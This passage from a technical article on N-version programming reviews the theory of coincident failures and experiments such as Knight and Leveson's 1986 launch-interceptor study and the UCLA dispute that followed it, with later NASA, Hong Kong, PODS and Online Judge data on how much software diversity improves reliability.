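covariance = P(both fail) × P(both succeed) − P(only the first fails) × P(only the second fails).

Salako notes that, in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the only negatively correlated pairs of programs were those that never failed together. Reliable programs can rarely be negatively correlated in any other way. For example, if two programs each fail on 1,000 of a million inputs, independence predicts one shared failure. Exactly one gives zero correlation and two or more give a positive correlation, so the correlation is negative only if the programs share no failures.

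Managers must therefore choose methods largely by judgement. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, trace how a requirement such as using two languages is supposed to work. The teams must make different mistakes, the mistakes must leave different faults in the code, and those faults must cause failures on different demands. Software engineers know something about which mistakes a method encourages, but much less about which demands will trigger failures or how often those demands occur. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, point out that a requirement might mainly prevent shared faults that hardly ever cause a failure, and so bring no practical gain.

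Requirements to use different methods also interact. Two languages and two testing methods can be combined in four ways, and knowing how the languages differ and how the testing methods differ is not enough to rank the combinations. Littlewood and Strigini still see some reason to prefer differences introduced early in a project. Teams that use different algorithms will probably also write different code, which may protect against a fault in a shared compiler, but using two compilers would not protect against a shared mistake in the algorithm. Early differences tend to cost more and are harder to apply correctly. Littlewood and Strigini advise keeping the teams separate and adopting any further measure that is cheap, plausible and free of obvious side effects.

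### How testing makes versions more alike

The models so far describe programs as their teams deliver them, but testing changes programs and can change how similar they are. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended the theory to cover this. They assume that testers recognise every failure and that programmers repair the fault completely without adding new ones. The remaining uncertainty is which test suite, or set of demands, the testers generate.

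Let θ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly drawn program still fails on demand x after testing with suite t. If two teams use the same development method but each version gets its own randomly generated suite, the versions still fail independently on a fixed demand:

P(both fail on x) = (E[θ(x, T)])²,

where the average is over all the suites T that testers might generate. If both versions go through the same suite, a variance appears:

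P(both fail on x) = (E[θ(x, T)])² + Var(θ(x, T)).

Suppose that every untested program fails on x, and that half of all possible suites reveal the fault. With separate suites, each version fails on x with probability 0.5, and both fail with probability 0.25. With a shared suite, testing repairs both versions or neither, so both fail with probability 0.5. Sharing the suite leaves each version's reliability unchanged but doubles the probability of a joint failure.

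Sharing tests can still make sense. If generating test suites is expensive and running them is cheap, the testers can run both suites on both versions. Each version then keeps only the faults that both suites missed, so neither the versions nor the pair can be worse than with one suite each. Popov and Littlewood recommend separate suites when running tests is the main expense and each version can go through only one suite. If generating and running tests are both expensive, their model does not settle which approach is better, and managers need detailed cost figures.

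With two different development methods, the variance becomes a covariance between the effects of the shared suite on each method's programs. In theory the covariance could be negative, and one shared suite would then produce a better pair of programs than two separate suites. Popov and Littlewood could not say what conditions would make it negative.

Back-to-back testing carries a greater risk. Testers run the versions on the same demands and investigate only when the outputs differ, so they don't have to work out the right answer to every demand. If joint failures always produce identical wrong outputs, this testing never detects them. Testers then fix only failures on demands that the other version handles correctly, so each version becomes more reliable but the 1-out-of-2 system does not improve at all. After exhaustive testing, the two versions would fail on exactly the same demands,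 and the second would add no protection. If joint failures always produce different wrong outputs, back-to-back testing works as well as checking every output against the correct answer.

Shared bug reports act much like shared tests. Popov and Littlewood suggest modelling a clarification sent to every team as a shared test suite that affects only the demands the clarification concerns.

Salako and Strigini generalised the result to any random influence that two teams share. If both teams use the same method, replacing the shared influence with two separate ones, drawn independently from the same probability distribution, never makes the pair less reliable on average. This also holds for different methods if the influence always helps or hinders both teams together, as a change of deadline probably would. Everything else must stay the same. Dropping a shared test without replacing it, for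 example, removes a link between the versions but leaves more faults in each.

A manager can also link the teams' work in a way that makes their versions differ more. Salako and Strigini suggest, for example, letting the teams choose their own algorithms but forbidding them to choose the same one. Suppose there are two algorithms, and on some demand 40 per cent of programs using the first fail and none using the second do. If each team chooses at random, each version fails on that demand with probability 0.2, and both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Under the manager's rule, one team always uses the second algorithm, so the versions never fail together on that demand, although each team's own chance of failure is still 0.2.

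## The Knight and Leveson experiment of 1986 and the dispute over it

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than independent ones would, but not how much more often. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, measured the excess for 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Two or more of the programs failed on the same input about ten times as often as independence predicts. Earlier experiments had found faults that several versions shared, but nobody had designed one to test independence. In two of them, the investigators accepted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, which would have hidden any identical wrong output. The 1986 result began a long dispute with Avizienis and his former students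 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

### One task and 27 programs

The programs had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program's input was a set of up to 100 points on a plane, representing radar echoes, and many parameters. The program first checked 15 launch conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the conditions in pairs. For each pair, the input specified whether both conditions had to hold, whether one was enough, or whether the pair did not count. The program unlocked the launch button only if every combination that mattered in the situation held. Its output included the intermediate results and had 241 values in all: a 15-by-15 table of true or false values, a list of 15 more, and the launch decision. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of the 241 was wrong, or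 if the program stopped with an error, such as trying to take the square root of a negative number.

The task came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in a study with three program versions. That study revealed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to their programmers.

Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote one program in Pascal for a graduate or final-year class. They were not to discuss the work with one another, but they could consult any book, since two companies might also use the same reference works. Knight and Leveson answered questions by email and sent the answer to everyone if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification. Every student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. They also received a function for comparing two numbers to limited precision,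 because in the earlier study, rounding differences had been hard to tell from failures.

Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each program so that the test would not filter the same faults out of all of them. The 27 accepted programs then ran on one million further random cases, on 15 computers, between May and September 1984. Their outputs were checked against an oracle, a 28th program originally written in FORTRAN for the Research Triangle Institute's study, which had already run on several million cases. If the oracle alone had been wrong on a case, all 27 programs would have appeared to fail on it, but no more than eight ever failed on the same case.

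Each case represented an unusual event on the radar, since most scans repeat the previous one. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million cases represent about twenty years of operation.

### How often the programs failed together

Most of the 27 programs were very reliable. Over a million test cases, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. The average program failed on about 700 cases, and the worst failed on 9,656, which was just over half of all the individual failures in the experiment.

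Even independent programs sometimes fail on the same case, so Knight and Leveson worked out how often this should happen. If the programs fail independently with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, the probability that none fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The probability that two or more programs fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. If failures were independent, the observed failure rates would give about 126 such cases in a million, but the programs produced 1,255. The table compares the observed counts with those expected under independence.

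| Programs failing on the same case | Cases observed | Cases expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 73 | under 0.001 |
| 6 | 32 | under 0.001 |
| 7 | 12 | under 0.001 |
| 8 | 2 | under 0.001 |

If the programs had failed independently, about a quarter as many double failures would be expected as actually occurred, and three or more programs would be expected to fail together on fewer than one case in the whole experiment. Three or more failed together on 704 cases.

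The test statistic compares this gap with the variation that chance would produce. If K is the number of cases with two or more failures and n is the total number of cases, then

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, the usual measure of its random variation, and comes to about 11. Knight and Leveson obtained z = 100.51, so the count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. If the programs had been independent, z would have exceeded 2.33 only once in a hundred such experiments. The result rules out chance as an explanation for the excess in these 27 programs, but it does not measure how far programs for a different task would depart from independence.

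The excess was also very uneven across pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 cases, so the two would be expected to share 0.3 failures if they failed independently. Other pairs failed almost independently. The program with the most failures shared 15 with a program that failed on 1,149 cases, compared with an expected 11.

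In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers or talking to fellow students at the same university would not fully explain the shared faults.

### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Bishop lists eight distinct mistakes that recurred, none in more than four programs.

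Many of the unshared faults were slips. One programmer wrote a function that, on one path, never set its result and so returned whatever was in that memory location, which caused 607 failures. Another typed the wrong index in a call that passed the coordinates of three points, so the second point received the first point's vertical coordinate. This caused 1,297 failures, surprisingly few for a program that mostly manipulates such points.

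The shared faults were more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because different angles between 0 and 180 degrees have different cosines. But near 0 and 180 degrees, the cosine hardly changes as the angle changes. An angle of 0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees, differs from zero in the third decimal place, but its cosine is about 0.9999995, which differs from 1 only in the seventh. The comparison function ignored very small differences, so it could treat two cosines as equal when it would have told the angles apart. Although the four programs shared this mistake, it seldom made them fail together. It caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but made two or more of them fail together on only eight cases.

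Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is zero if that point is at one end of the row and 180 degrees if it lies between the others. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the rest of their algorithms differed, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. If these failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 0.009 cases.

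Knight and Leveson blamed the first of these mistakes on a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the second on an incomplete analysis of the geometry. They believed none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

Shared mistakes cannot explain all the coincident failures. No mistake appeared in more than four programs, but five or more programs failed on 119 test cases, so each of those cases must have exposed at least two different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to the faults that caused them. Some of the faults were equivalent errors in logic made by different programmers. Others seemed quite different but still tended to cause failures on the same inputs. Some of these were in unrelated parts of the programs, which at first puzzled Knight and Leveson.

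Brilliant and colleagues attribute the shared failures to inputs that are special cases and cause difficulty at several points in the solution. One programmer mishandles such an input at an early step and another at a later step, and both programs fail on it. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, inputs of this kind have a high difficulty. Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor changes to how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such failures.

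*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes maps of two of these special cases, made by Knight and Paul Ammann. They varied two coordinates of the radar points, kept everything else fixed, and marked where the program gave a wrong answer. In both maps the wrong answers filled a solid patch, but the patches differed greatly in size. A grid spacing of 0.2 was fine enough to show one of them, while the other required a spacing of one millionth, on a plane where coordinates run from −40 to 40. Ammann and Knight also shifted the radar points slightly after a failure and ran the same program again. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of the second run also failing varied from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault.

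Part of the tenfold excess may be specific to this task. Bishop notes that the launch interceptor specification contains many OR operations, which cause error masking. A launch condition typically holds if any one group of echoes satisfies it, so a mistake about one group affects the result only when no other group qualifies. By Bishop's analysis, masking could make coincident failures ten or a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts, and he suggests that the task may be close to a worst case. The factor of ten is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of software, though masking would affect any real system that used the same logic.

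### What voting would have achieved

The same million cases show how much voting would have helped. One can choose three programs from the 27 in 2,925 ways, and each choice gives a 2-out-of-3 system. On a case where k programs fail, the number of these systems in which at least two programs fail is

C(k, 2) × (27 − k) + C(k, 3).

Adding this up over all the cases and dividing by 2,925 gives an average of 36.7 failures per million. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives the same figure and compares it with 698 for the average single program. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of 19.

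Much of that factor comes from one program. Without the worst program, the average single version fails on 354 cases and the average 2-out-of-3 system on 32, a factor of 11. The worst program greatly raises the average for single versions but raises the average for 2-out-of-3 systems much less, because the other two programs usually outvote it. Littlewood and colleagues describe the improvement as an order of magnitude, which fairly summarizes both figures. The software engineer Les Hatton later used these data to argue that several ordinary versions can be better value than one very good version.

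A 1-out-of-2 system would have done even better. The counts of coincident failures imply that an average pair of programs failed together on 13 cases in a million, about one fiftieth of the average failure rate of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been 0.36 in a million. Diversity therefore helped a great deal in this experiment, but the independence formula overstated the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

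The reliability of individual voting systems varied widely around these averages. Of the 2,925 possible systems, 335 contain at least two of the six programs that never failed, so none of these would have failed on any of the million cases. Some other systems were less reliable than some single programs. One such system combines the Virginia program with 323 failures, the Irvine program that also failed on all 323 of those cases, and another Virginia program that shared 325 failures with the Irvine one. This system would have failed on at least 325 cases. Nineteen of the 27 programs failed less often than that on their own, including the first of these three.

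### The objections from UCLA

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this task, and said the result might or might not extend to others. They did not claim that N-version programming never works, and suggested that a designer might reach the required reliability by using more versions and a model that allows for coincident failures. Their advice exists in two wordings. In one, they recommend deferring the method in crucial systems until more evidence is available. In the other, which they quote in their reply to their critics, they limit this recommendation to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence.

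Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, denied that the experiment had tested N-version programming. He regarded the method as a rigorous development process, and he found no documentation of that process in the 1986 paper. He concluded that the paper's figures measured only a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers". He also thought it too early to extrapolate from any such figures, because UCLA was still refining the process and each set of results reflected the process, specification and programmers of the time.

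In *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance* (1995), Avizienis sets out what the process requires. The teams may not discuss technical matters with one another, and they work in widely separated places and on different computers. A coordinating team handles all their questions and answers in writing. It keeps these messages so that if two versions share a fault, someone can search the messages for a leak between the teams.

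This criticism of how well the students were isolated fails. Knight and Leveson had also handled questions in writing, and some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart and did not know one another. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, so leaks between classmates are an unlikely cause. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that even perfect isolation does not make programs fail independently when some demands are harder than others.

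The complaint about weak development discipline is harder to dismiss. The students chose their own methods and tested their own programs, and Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, called acceptance testing with 200 random cases completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not be sufficient for such software, but pointed out that their average program failed on only 0.07 per cent of cases. They compared this with an earlier UCLA experiment with 18 programs, in which the average program failed on 27 per cent of its 100 test cases and the average three-version system on 20 per cent. They conceded that the comparison might be unfair, because the UCLA investigators may have chosen difficult cases.

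Their defence of the acceptance test was less consistent. In 1986 they described it as a realistic amount of validation for software of this type. In the reply they called it an artefact of the experiment and said it served only to check that the programs were fit to use before the students became unavailable.

A stricter development process might well have removed some of the shared faults, but the critics had no controlled comparison showing that it would. Knight and Leveson cite one result that suggests otherwise. In a study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. One possible reason is that the people who write the tests overlook the same special cases as the people who write the programs. A stricter process might still reduce the number of coincident failures, but the critics' objection gives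 no reason to expect that the remaining failures would be independent.

The use of students limits both sides' evidence. Of the 26 programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment who returned a questionnaire, 21 had worked in programming for less than a year outside their degree courses. The UCLA experiments also used students, though Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu pointed out that theirs worked in pairs, for a salary, during a twelve-week summer period without classes. Knight and Leveson could not see why any of this would stop people from making similar errors. They also mentioned an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program's failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no such experience. One case does not show how a group of professionals would have done. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes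 could be even more alike, because they have learned the same habits.

Avizienis and Lyu also objected that the task was too small. Its specification was six pages long, and one student had programmed it in 327 lines. The specification for their own task was 64 pages long, and the program needed at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both were small, since software engineers call a program medium-sized at 50,000 to 100,000 lines. The 1986 paper had already acknowledged that many faults in large systems arise where components connect, which an experiment on a small program cannot reproduce. This limitation applies equally to the UCLA results.

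Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only when a majority of versions make similar errors, whereas the 1986 analysis counted any coincident failure. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no output when one is needed has also failed. That is right for an aircraft in flight, but less so for a system that can safely stop when its versions disagree. The distinction made no difference in this experiment. Each of the 241 outputs is either true or false, so two programs that are wrong about the same output must give the same wrong value. If they were wrong about different outputs, a separate vote on each output could still recover the right answers. When Knight and Leveson repeated the votes this way, the results were identical to the originals.

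### The six-language experiment

The critics' main evidence was an experiment that Avizienis, Lyu and Werner Schutz reported in 1987. Six teams wrote an automatic landing program for an airliner, each in a different language: Pascal, C, Ada, Modula-2, Prolog and T. Before accepting the programs, the investigators removed 82 faults, including only one identical pair. After acceptance, testing revealed five more faults, again including one identical pair, and code inspection found another six, all different. Bishop attributes the two shared faults to procedural problems, namely illegible text in the specification and a team's failure to act on a change to it. Avizienis and Lyu said the results were in major disagreement with Knight and Leveson's.

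The two experiments, however, measured different things. The UCLA investigators counted identical faults, and Knight and Leveson counted failures on the same input. Neither count determines the other. Of the 27 launch interceptor programs, four had the same cosine mistake but rarely failed together, while others had different mistakes but often failed together. The number of faults in a program is also a poor guide to how often it fails. One program with seven faults failed on 883 cases, while the least reliable program had three faults and failed on 9,656.

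The UCLA investigators published no failure rates and no test of independence, and they simulated only 1,000 cases of use. Six programs drawn at random from Knight and Leveson's 27 would produce, on average, only about 0.2 coincident failures between pairs in 1,000 cases. The UCLA test would therefore probably have shown no coincident failures, even if its programs had been as dependent as Knight and Leveson's.

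The UCLA fault counts may reflect the same problem. Two of the 82 faults found before acceptance were identical, compared with two of the five found in later testing. These numbers are very small, but they fit Knight and Leveson's 1986 suggestion that compilers and testing may catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

Knight and Leveson also questioned how diverse the six programs were. Avizienis recommends that a specification state what a program must do but not how, so that teams are free to differ. But the 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms exactly and fixed which intermediate values each program had to calculate, because the system compared those values as it ran. The UCLA investigators acknowledged that they had overspecified part of the logic and that programmers had tended to follow the diagrams from top to bottom. They also proposed a rule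 against adding state variables that the specification did not mention, because the recovery mechanism could not check or correct them. When a specification settles the design, teams have fewer opportunities to make different design mistakes, and they all inherit any mistake it contains. Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left the algorithms open, so their experiment followed Avizienis's recommendation more closely than his own did.

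Avizienis objected even to the word "experiment", because it implies that other people can repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson replied that they had published both their procedure and their specification. They added that a NASA-led group, which included Avizienis's former student John Kelly, had since rejected the hypothesis of independent failures for another set of programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's. In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment from the original specification, with AI coding agents in place of students. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) discusses this comparison.

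## Other experiments with programs written by people

Students wrote all 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs for the same task, so the programs cannot show how much diversity usually helps. Other researchers have tried other tasks, professional programmers and far larger numbers of programs. In nearly all their experiments, the average diverse system failed less often than the average single program, but the improvement ranged from about twofold to more than a thousandfold. The table lists the main projects.

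| Project | Task | Programs | Programmers | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle University, from 1981 | Naval command and control | One system with backup modules | Professionals, with some novices in the last phase | 180 simulated missions |
| Project on Diverse Software (PODS), 1986 | Reactor shutdown | 3 | Experienced teams in three countries | About 600,000 cases |
| NASA and four universities, 1985 | Measuring an aircraft's acceleration | 20 | Graduate students in pairs | 920,746 cases |
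| Chinese University of Hong Kong, 2002 | The same as NASA's | 34 | Undergraduates in teams of four | 100,000 cases |
| Online Judge, data to 2004 | Short contest problems | 89,402 for 60 problems | Volunteers, mostly of student age | Usually 2,500 or 10,000 cases per problem |

### Projects with professional programmers

Anderson, Barrett and colleagues (1985) tested recovery blocks in *Software Fault Tolerance: An Evaluation*. A recovery block runs a backup module if the first module's output fails an acceptance test. They used a naval system of about 8,000 lines of code, which took in simulated radar, sonar and navigation data and let an operator direct helicopter attacks on a submarine. Professionals wrote it to normal commercial standards, according to van der Meulen's *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008).

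Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, reports the results of the three phases, each of 60 runs. The recovery blocks masked 68 per cent of failures in the first phase, 53 per cent in the second and 81 per cent in the third, or about 67 per cent on average. Leaving out failures of the recovery mechanism itself raises the average to 72 per cent. The mean time between failures rose from 0.31 to 0.74 hours. To use recovery blocks, the programmers had to write about 60 per cent more application software, and the system took 40 per cent longer to run.

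The masking rate was highest in the phase where inexperienced programmers had written some of the backup modules. No run could be repeated exactly, and the team had improved the recovery mechanism between phases, so the result does not show that novices write better backups. The trial also does not show how often two modules shared a fault. A recovery block can fail because the backup is wrong, the acceptance test misses an error, or the system restores its earlier state incorrectly.

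Experiments in the nuclear industry provide more evidence about where shared faults come from. At the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, three teams wrote a reactor shutdown program in three languages. Bishop reports that the project found 104 faults, 12 of them due to the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only two of the specification faults, so 10 of the 18 faults that remained came from the specification. In ten cases, two of the three programs had the same fault.

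PODS had teams in England, Norway and Finland write a program to shut down a reactor when its power rose too high. After the programs had passed their acceptance tests, the investigators ran them against one another and found seven more faults. All seven came from the specifications, and two of them were in both the Norwegian and the Finnish programs. The experienced teams had left no coding mistakes except two that they introduced while correcting other faults. Developing all three programs took nearly 2,300 hours, less than three times the nearly 1,000 hours that one took.

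A follow-up project, STEM, used early versions of two PODS programs in which the investigators could switch individual faults on and off. One program had 15 faults and the other 13, making 195 pairs with one fault from each. Simcox reports that about 80 per cent of the pairs caused failures independently or nearly so, nearly 15 per cent caused simultaneous failures, and 5 per cent never made both programs fail together. A minority of fault pairs can therefore cause most of the coincident failures.

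Bishop explains how some pairs of programs avoided failing together. One program's fault always produced a 1 where the right answer was 0, and the other's always produced a 0 where the right answer was 1, so both could never be wrong at once. The STEM tests also exposed a fault that the supposedly perfect final PODS programs shared, which had survived because the acceptance test was wrong.

### Two experiments with the same navigation task

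NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) report in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of a program for a navigation instrument. The instrument has eight accelerometers on the four triangular faces of a half-octahedron. The program must work out which accelerometers have failed and calculate the vehicle's acceleration from the others.

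Seven of the 20 versions passed every test, but on some cases as many as eight failed together. Bishop puts the average gain from a three-version system at only a factor of four. Depending on the operating conditions, 60 to 80 per cent of these systems masked every failure, while about a tenth cut failures by 20 per cent or less.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced the failures to the programmers' misconceptions. In one check, the program compares every pair of the four faces, making six comparisons. A face with a bad sensor should disagree with the other three, so three failed comparisons usually point to one face. Five versions, from three universities, mishandled the case in which four comparisons fail. Most of their programmers had wrongly assumed that this could not happen. Two of the five, one from Illinois and one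 from Virginia, failed on exactly the same inputs because of this mistake. Another failed in only 3 of the 15 ways that four comparisons can fail.

Walker and Caglayan also tested each pair of versions for independence. They attributed the correlated failures of 14 pairs to related misconceptions, but in another 17 pairs, unrelated mistakes caused failures on the same inputs. For example, several unrelated mistakes caused failures only when the sensors were badly misaligned or the permitted disagreement between faces was very small. Two other programs both omitted the reset of an output after a system failure, but this shared mistake never made them fail on the same input. These results agree with what Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found in the launch interceptor programs. Spreading the teams over several universities did not prevent related mistakes.

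For *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk gave a corrected version of the NASA specification to 34 student teams in Hong Kong. The finished programs had between 1,455 and 4,512 lines of C. In the final test, 30 programs had no failures and the other four failed a total of 4,731 times. Two or more programs failed together on only 57 test cases.

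If the programs failed independently, we would expect 63 such cases. The individual pairs behaved quite differently, even though the overall count looks like the result Chen and Avizienis had hoped for. The second column of figures below comes from multiplying the programs' overall failure rates. The third comes from doing the same within each operating state, such as "one sensor fails during the test", and adding up the results.

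| Pair of versions | Shared failures observed | Expected if independent overall | Expected if independent within each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| 29 and 34 | 32 | 37 | 18 |
| 22 and 29 | 0 | 17 | 2 |

Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as independence predicts, because both failed mainly when a sensor broke down during the test. Within a given state, their failures were close to independent, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. Version 29 failed only in exceptional states, where version 22 seldom failed, so the two never failed together. The total matches the prediction from independence almost perfectly because positive and negative correlations happened to cancel.

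Cai and colleagues estimate that a three-version system is 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as a single version. Their own counts do not support this range. They divided the 57 shared failures among the 5,984 possible three-version systems, then multiplied their estimate for pairs by 11. But each pair of versions belongs to 32 of those systems, and the vote fails in all 32 when both versions are wrong. By this count, the average three-version system fails on 0.30 cases in 100,000, about 460 times less often than a single version. A 1-out-of-2 system fails about 1,370 times less often than a single version.

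Even these figures depend on one program, version 34, which was involved in every shared failure. Its programmers had typed in some results for particular test cases instead of calculating them. Without version 34, Cai and colleagues would have seen no shared failures and could not have put an upper limit on the gain.

The Hong Kong researchers also compared their results with NASA's. They give the failure probability of a single NASA version as 0.069, fifty times their own. But they also report that the NASA programs produced almost 100,000 failures, which over 20 versions and 920,746 cases is a rate of about 0.005. At that rate, the Hong Kong programs were only about four times as reliable as NASA's. The same error inflates the gain they report for three NASA versions, which would be about 6 to 25 instead of 80 to 330.

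The NASA and Hong Kong teams made some of the same mistakes, although they worked seventeen years apart, in different countries and programming languages. Eleven NASA teams and four in Hong Kong forgot to reduce the sensor input to 12 bits. In both projects, the display module had the most related faults even though it was the easiest part of the program, perhaps because nobody thought it needed much care. Some NASA programs divided by zero when every sensor had failed, but none of the Hong Kong programs did. Cai and colleagues credit better teaching for this.

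A clear specification probably explains part of the improvement. Bishop reports that the NASA teams sent their coordinators an average of 150 questions each. In a later flight control project by the University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell, the average was 11. Seven of the 12 programs Bishop analyses from that project had no known faults after a first acceptance test, and 11 had none after a second. After the first test, voting among three versions cut failures by a factor of about 13, or 58 if one counts the voting system's ability to correct a version's errors as it runs.

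### Thousands of programs for the same problem

A few dozen programs are not enough to show how the gain changes as programs become more reliable. Van der Meulen found a much larger collection at the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid in Spain. Anyone can submit a program for one of about 1,500 problems, and the site tests it automatically. By May 2004, people from all over the world had submitted more than 2.5 million programs.

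Van der Meulen kept only each author's first attempt at a problem, since later attempts tend to repeat the same faults. He also dropped programs that got every demand wrong, many of which answered a different problem or formatted their output incorrectly. He chose problems with only one correct answer for each input. Voting can do harm when some inputs have several correct answers, because correct programs could disagree. Simcox describes an experiment by Scott with such inputs, in which undergraduates wrote 16 versions of a program for managing parcel deliveries and a majority vote was likely to be less reliable than a single version.

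For a problem called "3n+1", 13,575 people submitted programs and 5,506 were right at the first attempt. The first attempts produced only 258 different patterns of right and wrong answers, so many of the 8,069 people who failed had programs that went wrong on the same inputs, though most of these people had never met.

To see how the gain from a second program depends on reliability, van der Meulen removed the worst programs from the pool a few at a time and recalculated the average for 1-out-of-2 pairs. When the programs were unreliable, their failures were close to independent. When they were reliable, adding a second program reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average, far less than if the programs had failed independently. For two programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands, independent failures would give a factor of 10,000.

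Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests why. Suppose that one program in a hundred has a certain fault and the rest are perfect. If the fault affects every demand, a random program fails with probability 0.01 and a random pair with probability 0.0001, as independence predicts. If the fault affects only one demand in a thousand, the probabilities become 0.00001 and 0.0000001. The second program still reduces failures by a factor of 100, because it helps only when it lacks the fault, but independence now predicts a factor of 100,000. Faults in bad programs tend to affect many demands and are therefore more like the first case, while faults in good programs are more like the second.

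van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, extended the analysis to 89,402 programs for 60 problems. Pairing programs in different languages gave some additional benefit, but not much. The languages were C, C++ and Pascal, which are rather similar, so very different languages might help more. Van der Meulen also tested run-time checks, which examine whether an output is plausible without calculating it a second time. They helped much less than a second program, and less predictably, since it was largely luck whether a check happened to suit the faults that programmers made.

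These programs are very different from safety-critical software. They are short, the people who wrote them were unsupervised, and people who get an instant verdict and can try again have less reason to test carefully. The collection's strength is that the same pattern appears across many problems, which no experiment with a single task could show.

### Running one program again on a slightly different input

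Data diversity needs only one program. If an output fails a check, the system changes the input slightly, in a way that should not affect the right answer, and runs the program again. When Ammann and Knight tried this on the launch interceptor programs, the retries failed between 0 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the fault.

The size of the failure region accounts for much of this range. A small shift is likely to move the input out of a tiny region, such as the smaller of the two that Knight and Ammann mapped, but not out of a large one. Data diversity should therefore work well against mistakes that show up only at particular input values, and badly against a misunderstood requirement that affects a wide range of inputs. A larger shift would move the input out of more failure regions, but it might also change the right answer, for example by moving a radar point out of a circle.

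One can also combine the two methods. Simcox suggests that where sensor readings change slowly, each version could receive readings from a slightly different moment. The voter would then have to tolerate small differences between correct outputs.

### Several versions or one good one

Les Hatton, drawing on the launch interceptor data, argued in 1997 that a company would do better to spend its money on three programs than on improving one. According to a summary by Littlewood and colleagues, he judged that a vote among three ordinary programs improves on the reliability of a single ordinary program by a larger factor than one state-of-the-art program does. He also argued that the advantage of voting grows as the required reliability rises, even though the programs do not fail independently.

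Littlewood and colleagues object that this last step assumes voting helps more as versions get better. They tested the assumption on the launch interceptor programs by removing the worst versions one by one, to imitate a better development process. They also tested it on the NASA programs by comparing six operating states, labelled here by how many sensors had failed beforehand and whether another failed during the test.

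| Data | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, 2-out-of-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor, all 27 versions | 698 | 36.7 | 19 |
| Interceptor, without the worst 4 | 191 | 25.8 | 7 |
| Interceptor, without the worst 10 | 58 | 1.0 | 59 |
| Interceptor, without the worst 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |
| NASA, two failed before, one during | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |
| NASA, one before, one during | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
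| NASA, none before, one during | 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| NASA, two before, none during | 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| NASA, none before or during | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| NASA, one before, none during | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |

As the versions improve, the ratio tends to rise in the interceptor data, after an initial fall, and tends to fall in the NASA data. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and some of the figures are based on very few events. The ratio of 92, for instance, comes from about four test cases on which two of the remaining 12 versions failed together.

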